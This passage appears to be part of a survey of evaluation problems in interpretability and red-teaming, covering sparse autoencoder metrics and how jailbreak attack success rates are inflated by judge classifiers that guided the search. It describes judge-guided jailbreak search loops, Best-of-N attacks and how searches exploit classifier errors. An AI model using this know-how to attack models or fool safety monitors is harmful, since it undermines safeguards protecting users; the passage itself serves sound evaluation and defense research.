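*x* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> + … + *a*<sub>*m*</sub>*f*<sub>*m*</sub>,

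where each *f*<sub>*j*</sub> is a direction that stands for one feature and *a*<sub>*j*</sub> is how strongly that feature is present. There are many more features than numbers (*m* is much larger than *n*), but at any one token nearly all the strengths are zero.

The autoencoder tries to learn this breakdown. Its *encoder* reads *x* and computes a strength *z*<sub>*j*</sub> for each dictionary entry. Its *decoder* holds the entries themselves, the directions *d*<sub>*j*</sub>, and adds them up in those strengths to give the rebuilt activation *x̂*. The standard training loss is

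loss = E[‖*x* − *x̂*‖<sup>2</sup> + *λ*(|*z*<sub>1</sub>| + … + |*z*<sub>*m*</sub>|)],

where E means the average over many activations. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, and *λ* sets how heavily it counts. Some designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active entries directly, which leaves the squared error as essentially the whole loss.

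Explained variance is

1 − E‖*x* − *x̂*‖<sup>2</sup> / E‖*x* − *x̄*‖<sup>2</sup>,

where *x̄* is the average activation. The denominator depends only on the activations, so it is the same for every autoencoder trained on that layer. Explained variance is therefore the first term of the loss, divided by a constant and subtracted from 1. If the denominator is 40 and the squared error is 6, explained variance is 0.85. Training that cuts the error to 4 raises it to 0.90.

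Close reconstruction is easy without sparsity. If a layer outputs 2,000 numbers, any 2,000 independent directions can rebuild every activation perfectly, even if they are picked at random. The method and the metric therefore both depend on the further assumption that a dictionary must consist of the model's own features if it rebuilds activations closely *from few entries*.

### Why the wrong dictionary can have the lower loss

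Suppose a model has a direction *f*<sub>1</sub> for "French" and a direction *f*<sub>2</sub> for "capital city", at right angles and each of length 1. In the training text, only the word "Paris" activates them, and it always activates both at strength 1. The activation for "Paris" is then *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>, which has length √2.

One autoencoder learns the two true directions. Another learns a single merged direction halfway between them, also of length 1.

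| Dictionary | Strengths on "Paris" | Squared error | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "French" and "capital city" | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2*λ* |
| One merged direction | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41*λ* |

Explained variance is 1 for both dictionaries, so it doesn't distinguish them. The merged dictionary is wrong but has the lower loss. This is still true if the loss counts active entries instead of adding up their strengths, since the merged dictionary uses one entry and the true one uses two.

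Two features that always occur together may still be distinct, because later layers may use them separately. For example, one attention head might read only "French" to choose the language of a reply. The activations of this layer alone are not enough to determine whether there are one or two features.

More varied text would only partly help. If "Lyon" activates "French" alone and "Rome" activates "capital city" alone, the dictionary needs both true directions. An autoencoder with spare capacity can still add the merged direction as a third entry and lower its loss by 0.59*λ* every time "Paris" appears.

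The problem is old in *sparse coding*, the field that sparse autoencoders come from. *PhysSAE* (2026), which trains autoencoders on neural networks that solve physics equations, notes that infinitely many dictionaries can reach the same reconstruction and sparsity. Sparse coding can identify the true dictionary under some conditions, but nobody knows whether language model activations meet them.

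### Planted features

To measure how often an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well has also learned the right dictionary, researchers need activations whose features they know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features, and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them in varying strengths. Their autoencoders had 3,200 dictionary entries and aimed for 20 active ones, so the settings matched the way the data was made.

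A planted feature counted as recovered if some dictionary entry pointed in nearly the same direction, with a threshold of 0.8 on the *cosine* between them. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs that differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries for each activation. BatchTopK keeps that number on average across a batch, JumpReLU sets entries below a learned threshold to zero, and Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

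In the more realistic version of the experiment, the features' frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. All four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. Missing a feature that appears once in 100,000 activations adds almost nothing to an autoencoder's average error.

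When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 of 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly, with explained variances of roughly 0.67 or slightly higher. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

The artificial data contain no noise, so the true features in the right strengths would have scored an explained variance of 1, and 0.71 was not a high score. Someone who knew this could tell that the autoencoders had fallen short, but not that TopK had found about five times as many features as the others. With a real model, nobody knows the highest score a sparse dictionary could reach.

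The metric did better on SynthSAEBench, an artificial data set in which features are correlated. Korznikov and colleagues report explained variance there alongside the average cosine between each true feature and its closest dictionary entry. The two measures rank the eight autoencoders they tested in the same order, except for one swapped pair of neighbors. Explained variance may therefore be a fair guide to which of two autoencoders is better. It is a much weaker guide to whether either is good, since a BatchTopK autoencoder with an explained variance of 0.89 had an average cosine of only 0.49.

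Both data sets consist of sparse sums of directions, the structure that the autoencoder assumes, so a success on them would be open to the same objection as the inverse crime. A failure is more informative, because real activations are unlikely to be easier. TopK's near-perfect result therefore calls for caution, and its advantage did not carry over to real language models.

### Autoencoders with frozen parts

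For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three null baselines, each of which stops part of the autoencoder from learning:

- *Frozen decoder*: the dictionary directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder's directions are random and never change, so chance largely decides which texts activate each entry. The decoder and the activation thresholds still learn.

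They trained these on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 73,728 and 131,072 entries. Besides explained variance, they used two tests that SAE researchers commonly cite. In *sparse probing*, they pick the one entry that differs most between two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measure how well it tells them apart. In *causal editing*, they swap entries between the words "Paris" and "Tokyo". After a perfect edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language people speak in Paris. The score averages success at changing the one fact and at preserving the others.

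These are the results for BatchTopK with 160 active entries, averaged over three runs:

| Version | Gemma: explained variance | Gemma: probing | Gemma: editing | Llama: explained variance | Llama: probing | Llama: editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
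| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude from these results that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders. On Gemma, they quote baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, against 0.72 for trained autoencoders on both. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and neither baseline does that well on both tests.

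The fully trained autoencoders also did better in the paper's own significance tests, which covered two layers of Gemma and one of Llama. Their advantage was significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three runs each, a difference that isn't significant could still be real.

An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it fails to change the one fact but preserves all the others. On Llama, one frozen JumpReLU autoencoder had an explained variance of 0.000, meaning it had learned nothing useful, and scored 0.485. The fully trained version scored 0.527. The baselines come close to the trained autoencoders on this test mainly because the trained autoencoders score barely higher than an edit that does nothing.

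Of the baselines, the soft-frozen decoder comes closest overall, but it is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that start (because 0.8<sup>2</sup> + 0.6<sup>2</sup> = 1). Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so an entry that reaches 0.6 with a real feature has learned a great deal about it.

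Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that random starting points would almost never have a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature, but that doesn't rule out this kind of partial learning. When they also tightened the limit to 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.69, while probing stayed at 0.64 and editing at 0.68. This supports their view that probing and editing scores depend only weakly on how freely the directions can move. Even at 0.95, though, an entry can reach a cosine of 0.31 with a feature.

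The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and they reconstruct much worse. With JumpReLU on Gemma, explained variance was 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.61 with a frozen encoder, compared with 0.85 after full training. When only the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn which texts should activate each entry, so the good probing score of this version may reflect real learning. The frozen encoder is therefore the fairer comparison for probing. On Gemma it scored 0.64, compared with 0.72 after full training and 0.50 for guessing.

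That 0.64 is still surprisingly high for entries that respond to random patterns. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of entries, a few will match almost any concept by chance. They say their results criticize how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not the autoencoders themselves, and the evidence best supports this narrower claim. A fully trained autoencoder usually beats its frozen versions, but often by so little that a good score on its own shows hardly anything.

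### Descriptions that one language model writes and checks

Nobody can read through 73,728 dictionary entries by hand, so researchers turn to automated interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues did it this way for 200 random entries from each autoencoder:

1. Collect up to 15 passages that activate the entry most strongly.
2. Ask GPT-4o-mini for a short description, such as "math expressions".
3. Give a second copy of GPT-4o-mini the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the entry.
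4. Ask it which ones do. Its accuracy is the entry's interpretability score, and guessing gives 0.5.

When the same model writes and checks the descriptions, the check can miss that model's unusual uses of words. Suppose GPT-4o-mini writes "formal language" to describe any text with long sentences. A second copy may interpret the phrase the same way and predict well, while a person given the same description would predict badly. Using a different model as the checker would catch some of these cases.

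The score tests whether a description predicts when a dictionary entry is active. A description unrelated to the autoencoder's activations should score about 0.5, so a higher score is informative. But the score doesn't test whether the model under study uses the entry's direction for anything. Fully trained BatchTopK autoencoders averaged 0.90 and soft-frozen ones 0.88. With a frozen encoder, about 30 percent of entries still scored above 0.7.

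In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) went further and randomized the language model itself. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers, keeping the original token embeddings in some versions. They trained autoencoders on the activations. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and checked them by judging whether the words marked in a passage activated the entry.

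Heap and colleagues found that interpretability scores for the random and trained versions of the largest Pythia model overlapped, even though a random network has no learned features to find. Explained variance and other standard measures were also broadly similar. The interpretability scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared.

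One possible explanation is that even a random network turns the word "bridge" into much the same activation each time, so an autoencoder can learn an entry for it that a language model can easily describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. In random networks, entries tended to respond to one token or a few. In trained networks, they became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. The autoencoders had found something different in the trained models that the standard scores didn't reflect.

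Other researchers have found larger gaps between trained and random models. In a 2023 study of one-layer language models, Bricken and colleagues got clearly better interpretability scores from the trained models, and Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a wider gap in their smallest models. They conclude that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has captured what a trained model has learned, but they don't claim that autoencoders fail to capture it. Their conclusion fits the finding that a rule can score well on such tests without using the description.

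Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) point out that averages can also mislead because picking entries at random gives a rare entry as much weight as one that is active all the time. If the entries that are most often active are the hardest to describe, the average score can be high even though most of what the autoencoder does is unclear. The researchers tried weighting each entry by how often it is active.

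### Tests on outside tasks

Several groups have tested whether autoencoders help with tasks that have independent right answers, which avoids relying on reconstruction or descriptions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 data sets for training probes on tasks such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. An ordinary probe uses all of a layer's activations, while an SAE probe uses only the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose activations differ most between the two classes.

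Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a researcher who tries five ordinary kinds of probe on each data set and keeps whichever does best on validation data. With SAE probes added to the options, the researcher would have picked one for 14 of the 113 data sets, and average performance on the test data would have dropped slightly. SAE probes were no more useful when training data were scarce or unbalanced, and they did no better than ordinary probes when some labels were wrong, although the team had expected a dictionary of clean concepts to help in these conditions.

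One dictionary entry detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The entry responded to the English phrase, but its description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't specify a language.

Kantamneni and colleagues also show that the result depends on the baseline. SAE probes that read only the last token of a text beat ordinary probes on 2.2 percent of the data sets. When the SAE probes could read every token, they won on 19.6 percent, but the ordinary probes were still reading only the last token. When the researchers let the ordinary probes use the whole text too, the figure fell to 8.7 percent.

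They also compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs reconstructed activations better for a given number of active entries, but any improvement in probing was too small to be statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers conclude that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

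Smith and colleagues chose a task closer to safety, detecting prompts from users who want help with something harmful. They trained probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit even the training data. A probe that used about 20 entries did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

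They then trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations. These probes were also significantly worse on the new jailbreaks than probes trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent. Explained variance treats all errors of the same size alike, so an autoencoder can score well and still lose the small part of the activation that a safety monitor needs.

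A third test, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, covers both detecting a concept in text and *steering*, which means changing a model's activations so that it brings a concept into its answers. A language model grades the steered answers from 0 to 2, with low marks if they are off topic or garbled. These are average scores on two Gemma models:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
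|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE entry, chosen by its automatic description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry, chosen using labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

*AxBench* took its concepts from the automatic descriptions of the autoencoders' own entries. If a description is wrong, the benchmark tests the entry on a concept that the entry never represented. Wu and colleagues accept that this explains part of the poor result, and the last row of the table supports them. Choosing entries with labeled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as the score for counting words, but didn't improve steering. Kantamneni and colleagues found a mislabeled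 entry that picked out Italian subjects almost perfectly, although its description read "names of researchers and scientific authors".

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* was unfair to autoencoders for this reason. They labeled entries using Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. For example, they labeled an entry "baseball" if it was active mostly in posts with that tag. They kept the 50 best matches from each site and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several sites, the entries steered about as well as the LoRA result in *AxBench*. Prompting still worked better, but they consider that comparison unfair because developers train these models to follow prompts.

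The reply is convincing about what autoencoders can do at their best, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from the whole list, while Jørgensen and Hansen selected the entries that best fitted common topics. Both findings can be true if a dictionary has some excellent entries among many that are mislabeled or of little use. A researcher who already has labeled examples could also train a probe on them.

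Defenders of autoencoders also say that their real use is to reveal things nobody thought to look for, and there is some evidence for this. Smith and colleagues used them to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, which a probe could have exploited. Kantamneni and colleagues found an entry that was active on ungrammatical sentences and used it to find many sentences that a well-known data set had wrongly labeled as grammatical. On these sentences, the entry was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe. They later found that ordinary probes could also reveal the labeling problem, but they first noticed it with the autoencoder.

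The autoencoders were not trained on any of these tasks, so good results would have been hard to dismiss as the method meeting its own objective. Bad results are harder to interpret. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a slight advantage. Smith and colleagues add that the model may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the autoencoder should not find one. Still, several tests now show that current dictionaries are less useful than people hoped. On the MIB benchmark, for example, SAE features did no better than single neurons. Google DeepMind's team has made autoencoder research a lower priority and advises those who continue it to spend less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

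### Whether a second run finds the same features

If an autoencoder finds the features that a model uses, a second one trained on the same activations from a different random start should find them too. To check, researchers compute the cosine between every entry in one dictionary and every entry in the other, then pair the entries to maximize the total cosine. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also uses a stricter count, following Paulo and Belrose, in which a feature is shared only if the encoders and the decoders give the same pairing and both cosines are above 0.7.

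The agreement is often poor. In *PhysSAE*, paired entries had an average cosine similarity of about 0.35. The paper describes the dictionaries as equally valid ways of breaking up the same activations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any one of them lists the network's features.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and measured each one's reconstruction and its feature agreement with an autoencoder trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to the 500-million-token level after 5 million tokens. But only 2 percent of the features passed the strict matching test at that point, and 29 percent passed at 50 million. Someone who tracked only reconstruction might have stopped training when nearly all the features were still going to change.

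In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared many runs across different models, layers and dictionary sizes. The features that reappeared from run to run contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable features mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. As groups, however, they covered the same small regions of activation space each time, so the researchers conclude that they are not just noise. Two autoencoders can find the same region but divide it into different features.

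This is reassuring for anyone who uses the dictionary as a whole, but less so for someone who wants to label, ablate or steer with a single unstable entry, since another run would have divided the features differently. Gerasimov and colleagues had some success pooling features from several runs, which gave more stable autoencoders with the same explained variance.

Agreement between runs is limited evidence that the features are right, because every run minimizes the same loss. Ghosh and colleagues prove that autoencoders trained on smaller and larger samples converge to the same features as the data grow, but they have to assume that every dictionary with the lowest possible loss contains the same features. That assumption can hold even when the features are wrong. In the "Paris" example, every run that reached the lowest loss would find the same merged direction.

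## Red-team attacks scored by the classifier that guided them

Explained variance and ablation scores are formulas, so anyone who applies them to the same activations gets the same number. Harm has no such formula, so red-teaming researchers rely on judges that make mistakes. An automated search that follows a judge's scores can end up collecting outputs that the judge scored wrongly.

Such a search typically runs in a loop:

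1. The search proposes prompts that might draw out a harmful reply.
2. The model under test replies.
3. A judge scores each reply.
4. The search keeps the prompts with the highest scores and bases new ones on them.

After the search, the same judge or a similar one decides which requests succeeded, and researchers report the attack success rate (ASR). Both the search and the ASR depend on the assumption that the replies the judge flags are harmful. If many of them are harmless, the search moves toward such replies and the ASR stays high.

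Attacks differ in how much they use the judge. Some generate all their attempts before any judge scores them. Others use the judge to select the best of many replies, or use its score to guide each new prompt.

### An early search guided by a classifier

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used this design in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* to test a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind. Gopher also generated the test questions. A much smaller version of Gopher, trained on conversations that people had labeled as offensive or not, classified the chatbot's replies.

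Gopher wrote half a million questions without any feedback, and the classifier flagged 3.7 percent of the replies. Perez and colleagues then fed the classifier's scores back to Gopher in three ways and measured each result with the same classifier.

| How the search used the classifier | Replies flagged |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.7% |
| Favored high-scoring questions as examples for new ones | 7.7% |
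| Trained on questions that drew flagged replies | 8.7% |
| Trained to maximize the classifier's score, at three settings | 13.9%, 27.7% and 42.3% |

Questions that paid human testers had written for an earlier data set drew flagged replies 11.7 percent of the time. The rise to 42.3 percent shows that the search learned to get replies flagged. At that setting, 78 percent of the questions contained the same word, so the search had settled on one pattern, which may have exposed a weakness in the chatbot, the classifier or both.

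Perez and colleagues also analyzed flagged replies and found insults and discriminatory jokes, so the search did uncover some real failures. The number is less clear, because we can't work out what share of the flagged replies were offensive from the classifier's 84.5 percent accuracy on labeled conversations. If the classifier catches 90 percent of offensive replies, a flag rate of 3.7 percent could mean that the chatbot is offensive 4 percent of the time and there are almost no false alarms. It could also mean that the chatbot is offensive 1 percent of the time and the classifier wrongly flags 2.8 percent of its harmless replies.

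If a classifier produces many false positives, Perez and colleagues advise using it only to find candidates, which people or other classifiers should then check.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand accounts of surprising AI behavior, quotes Mikayel Samvelyan on how the Rainbow Teaming project later ran into this problem. The project's search built an archive of prompts by maximizing a classifier's probability of "unsafe". Some prompts were so unusual that they confused the classifier as well as the model under test. The classifier began to flag safe replies, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't work.

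Samvelyan's team switched to a judge that compares replies instead of scoring each one, and found it harder to fool. The account gives no figures for how often the original judge counted failed attacks as successes, or how often the new one still did.

### How many tries turn rare errors into successes

A judge can inflate the ASR even if the search doesn't adapt to the judge's scores. Suppose a model never complies with a harmful request, and the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of its replies as harmful. With one try per request, the ASR is about 1 percent.

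An attacker may get 100 tries at each request, where the attack succeeds if the judge flags any of the replies. If the model never complies and the judge wrongly flags each reply with an independent 1 percent probability, the chance that it flags none of them is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent. The ASR is therefore about 63 percent.

In general, with a false positive rate *f* and *N* tries, the expected ASR for a perfectly safe model is

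1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

| False positive rate | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

A real judge's errors are unlikely to be independent, because it may be prone to mistakes on some topics and reliable on others. If it wrongly flags 2 percent of replies to half of the requests and none of the replies to the rest, its average error rate is still 1 percent, but the attack success rate (ASR) after 100 tries is 43 percent. If all its errors fall on the same 1 percent of requests, the ASR stays at 1 percent however many tries the attacker gets.

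Guidance from the judge has the opposite effect, because it steers the search toward replies that the judge is likely to flag. If guidance raises the false positive rate from 1 to 5 percent, 20 tries inflate the attack success rate about as much as 100 tries do at 1 percent.

Asking the same judge to confirm the result doesn't help, since it has already flagged the reply the search selected. A separate judge could catch most of these errors. If it also had a 1 percent false positive rate, made its errors independently and scored only the selected replies, the 63 percent would fall to 0.6 percent. But two judges built in similar ways may well make similar mistakes.

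Chouldechova and colleagues reran an attack in which one scorer picks the best of many replies and a separate judge decides whether it succeeded. The original researchers had trained both in the same way, on different samples of the same kind of data. When the judge did both jobs, the attack success rate was only modestly higher than with the separate scorer. This may be because most of the selected replies were real successes, or because the scorer and the judge shared many of their errors.

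Extra tries produce more real successes too. A model that truly complies 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of complying at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues take the number 392 from a published comparison in which one attack scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The higher-scoring attack had 392 replies to choose from for each request, while the other had only one.

They also tried repeating requests without any attack. On Llama 2 7B, 50 repetitions gave an ASR of 0.83. In a large published comparison using the same requests, the best attack on that model scored 0.88 and most others scored less than 0.6, although the judges were not identical. An attack that needs many tries should therefore at least beat plain repetition with the same number of tries and the same judge.

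### Correcting for precision

Researchers can adjust the attack success rate (ASR) if they know how often a judge's flags are right. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Three people had labeled each reply, and the majority label was treated as correct.

HarmBench's own classifier, which many red-teaming papers use, agreed with the human majority on 90 percent of the replies. Its *recall*, the share of harmful replies that it flagged, was 0.974. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that were right, was 0.835. Gao proposes the correction

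corrected ASR ≈ reported ASR × precision.

Gao also tested three general language models given only a short grading instruction. Their precision and recall imply the following results on the same replies, about 45 percent of which the human majority judged harmful.

| Judge | Recall | Replies flagged | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.974 | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.648 | 36.2% | 29.4% |
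| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.174 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.059 | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The correction works well for the HarmBench classifier but makes the other three results worse. Multiplying by precision removes false positives but doesn't restore the harmful replies the judge missed, so the corrected figure equals the true rate multiplied by recall. Gao says the correction doesn't suit judges with low recall, and that better instructions might have improved the three language models' grading.

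Precision also depends on what share of the replies are harmful. Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier flagged about 16 percent of the harmless replies. If it made errors at the same rates on a safer model that complies only 2 percent of the time, it would flag 17.6 percent of that model's replies. Multiplying by 0.835 gives 14.7 percent, about seven times the true rate. The classifier's precision on this model would be only 0.11, because nearly all of the model's replies are harmless.

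A correction based on error rates avoids this particular problem. Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the judge's recall, and let FPR be its false positive rate. Then

true rate = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the safer model, this is (0.176 − 0.16) / (0.974 − 0.16), or 2 percent. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the estimator assumes the judge is better than random guessing, meaning its TPR is higher than its FPR.

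The estimate becomes unstable when the two rates are close, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). For Qwen2.5-3B, the rates differ by only about 0.05, so a one-percentage-point error in the share of replies flagged would change the estimated true rate by about 19 points. For the HarmBench classifier, the same error would change it by little more than one point.

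Researchers can reuse a judge's false positive and false negative rates on a new model only if those rates stay the same for that model's replies. A judge-guided search makes this doubtful because it targets the replies on which the judge's false positive rate is highest. Researchers can't use human labels collected before the search to measure how much that rate has risen.

### A human audit of four judges

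Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels on replies that attacks had actually produced. They took 100 HarmBench requests and ran five attacks on four language models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The attacks consulted a judge to different degrees:

- Best-of-N made up to 10,000 tries per request and kept the reply most likely to be harmful according to a judge.
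- GCG-REINFORCE used a judge's score throughout its search.
- Direct prompting, GCG and PAIR worked without feedback from a judge, according to the paper, although its description of PAIR does mention such feedback.

A judge called StrongREJECT first scored every reply. People then rated the replies it had flagged from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers labeled 2,370 replies themselves, and labelers hired through an outside service labeled another 4,272 after passing a short test. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labelers' assignments and agreed with 95 percent of them.

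The raters were told to look for willingness to comply, not accuracy. A reply with instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful, so useless content alone can't explain why the raters judged many flagged replies harmless.

Schwinn and colleagues compared the labels with the verdicts of four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier, on a set of 2,746 replies. Half of the replies were harmful, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. On replies to direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right 45 percent of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58 percent for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

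Changing the threshold for what counts as harmful would not have solved the problem. On Llama 3.1 8B, another of the judges, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, where guessing gives 0.5. The lowest value was for GCG-REINFORCE, which relies heavily on a judge, and the highest was for plain GCG. One would expect this if the search had exploited a judge's errors, but the evidence is a single comparison on one model.

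Correcting for precision also changed which attack looked best. In the comparison that Schwinn and colleagues highlight, Best-of-N had the highest reported attack success rate but the lowest corrected rate. With 10,000 tries per request, an attack can accumulate false positives even from a judge that rarely makes them.

The near-chance accuracy applies only to replies that StrongREJECT had flagged. Suppose that out of 1,000 replies, 900 are plain refusals that every judge classifies correctly, and StrongREJECT flags the other 100. A second judge that is right on half of those 100 is still right on 95 percent of all 1,000. This probably explains much of the difference between the near-chance accuracy and the 90 percent accuracy that Gao found for the HarmBench classifier.

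Schwinn and colleagues chose this filter because labeling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up their budget. The filter makes sense for studying false positives, which inflate the ASR. But nobody labeled the replies that StrongREJECT classified as safe, so the audit can't show how many real successes StrongREJECT missed. The correction can therefore only lower an attack's ASR, even if the judge missed many of its successes.

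The paper gives the number of labeled replies as 6,642 in most places and 6,442 in one. The 6,442 is probably a typo, since the two groups of labels add up to 6,642. More seriously, the paper reports 1,437 harmful replies as 78 percent of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22 percent, but 1,437 is 22 percent of 6,642.

Either the percentages or the labels are the wrong way round. StrongREJECT's flags were right about 22 percent of the time if 1,437 replies were harmful, and about 78 percent if 5,205 were. The paper also states that the number of replies falls as the harm rating rises from 1 to 5, which suggests that most were harmless and that 22 percent is correct. Neither version fits the paper's description of the data as "relatively balanced".

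Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request before concluding that an attack worked. If each flag has a 22 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five is right is 71 percent. But a judge that misclassifies one reply to a request may misclassify the next for the same reason, in which case the extra flags add little.

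They also propose a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, where average accuracy rises to 70 percent. Some of that improvement probably comes from the selection itself, because they used the same labels to choose the requests and to calculate the new average.

### Why one judge for everyone isn't enough

Using the same judge for every system looks like a fair way to compare them, since any error affects them all. Chouldechova and colleagues show that this is true only if the judge's error rates are the same for each system. If α is the true success rate, the expected ASR for one try per request is

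E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against both system A and system B, and the judge is right on 80 percent of the replies from each. Yet the expected ASR is 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B. These error rates produce the gap:

| System | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | True success rate | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
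| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The judge misses more harmful replies from A and raises more false alarms on B. A reader comparing their attack success rates would conclude that A is safer. More data would only make that reader more confident, because the gap isn't due to chance.

Chouldechova and colleagues give real examples of judges making uneven errors. The developers of one attack noticed that two of their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of replying safely for harmful output, which rarely happened with other models. HarmBench reports that the attack success rate fell as models' outputs got longer. Chouldechova and colleagues think a plausible reason is that judges' error rates vary with the length of a reply, which could make a model that gives long replies look safer than one that gives short replies.

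The same problem affects comparisons between attacks. Some attacks make the tested model produce garbled or invented replies, which a judge may misclassify as compliance. One team found that its judge had flagged replies containing only special markers, so the team filtered them out. An attack that causes more such replies will get a higher ASR from the same judge, even if it elicits no more harmful content. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack.

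### Self-reported and cross-checked success

In many published comparisons, each attack has its own judge. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, reran five attacks that work through conversation, using 159 HarmBench requests. They first scored each attack with the judge from its original design, then counted a success only if three different judges all agreed. These are the ASRs, in percent, for two of the four models they tested:

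| Attack | GPT-4o, own judge | GPT-4o, all three judges | GPT-5, own judge | GPT-5, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
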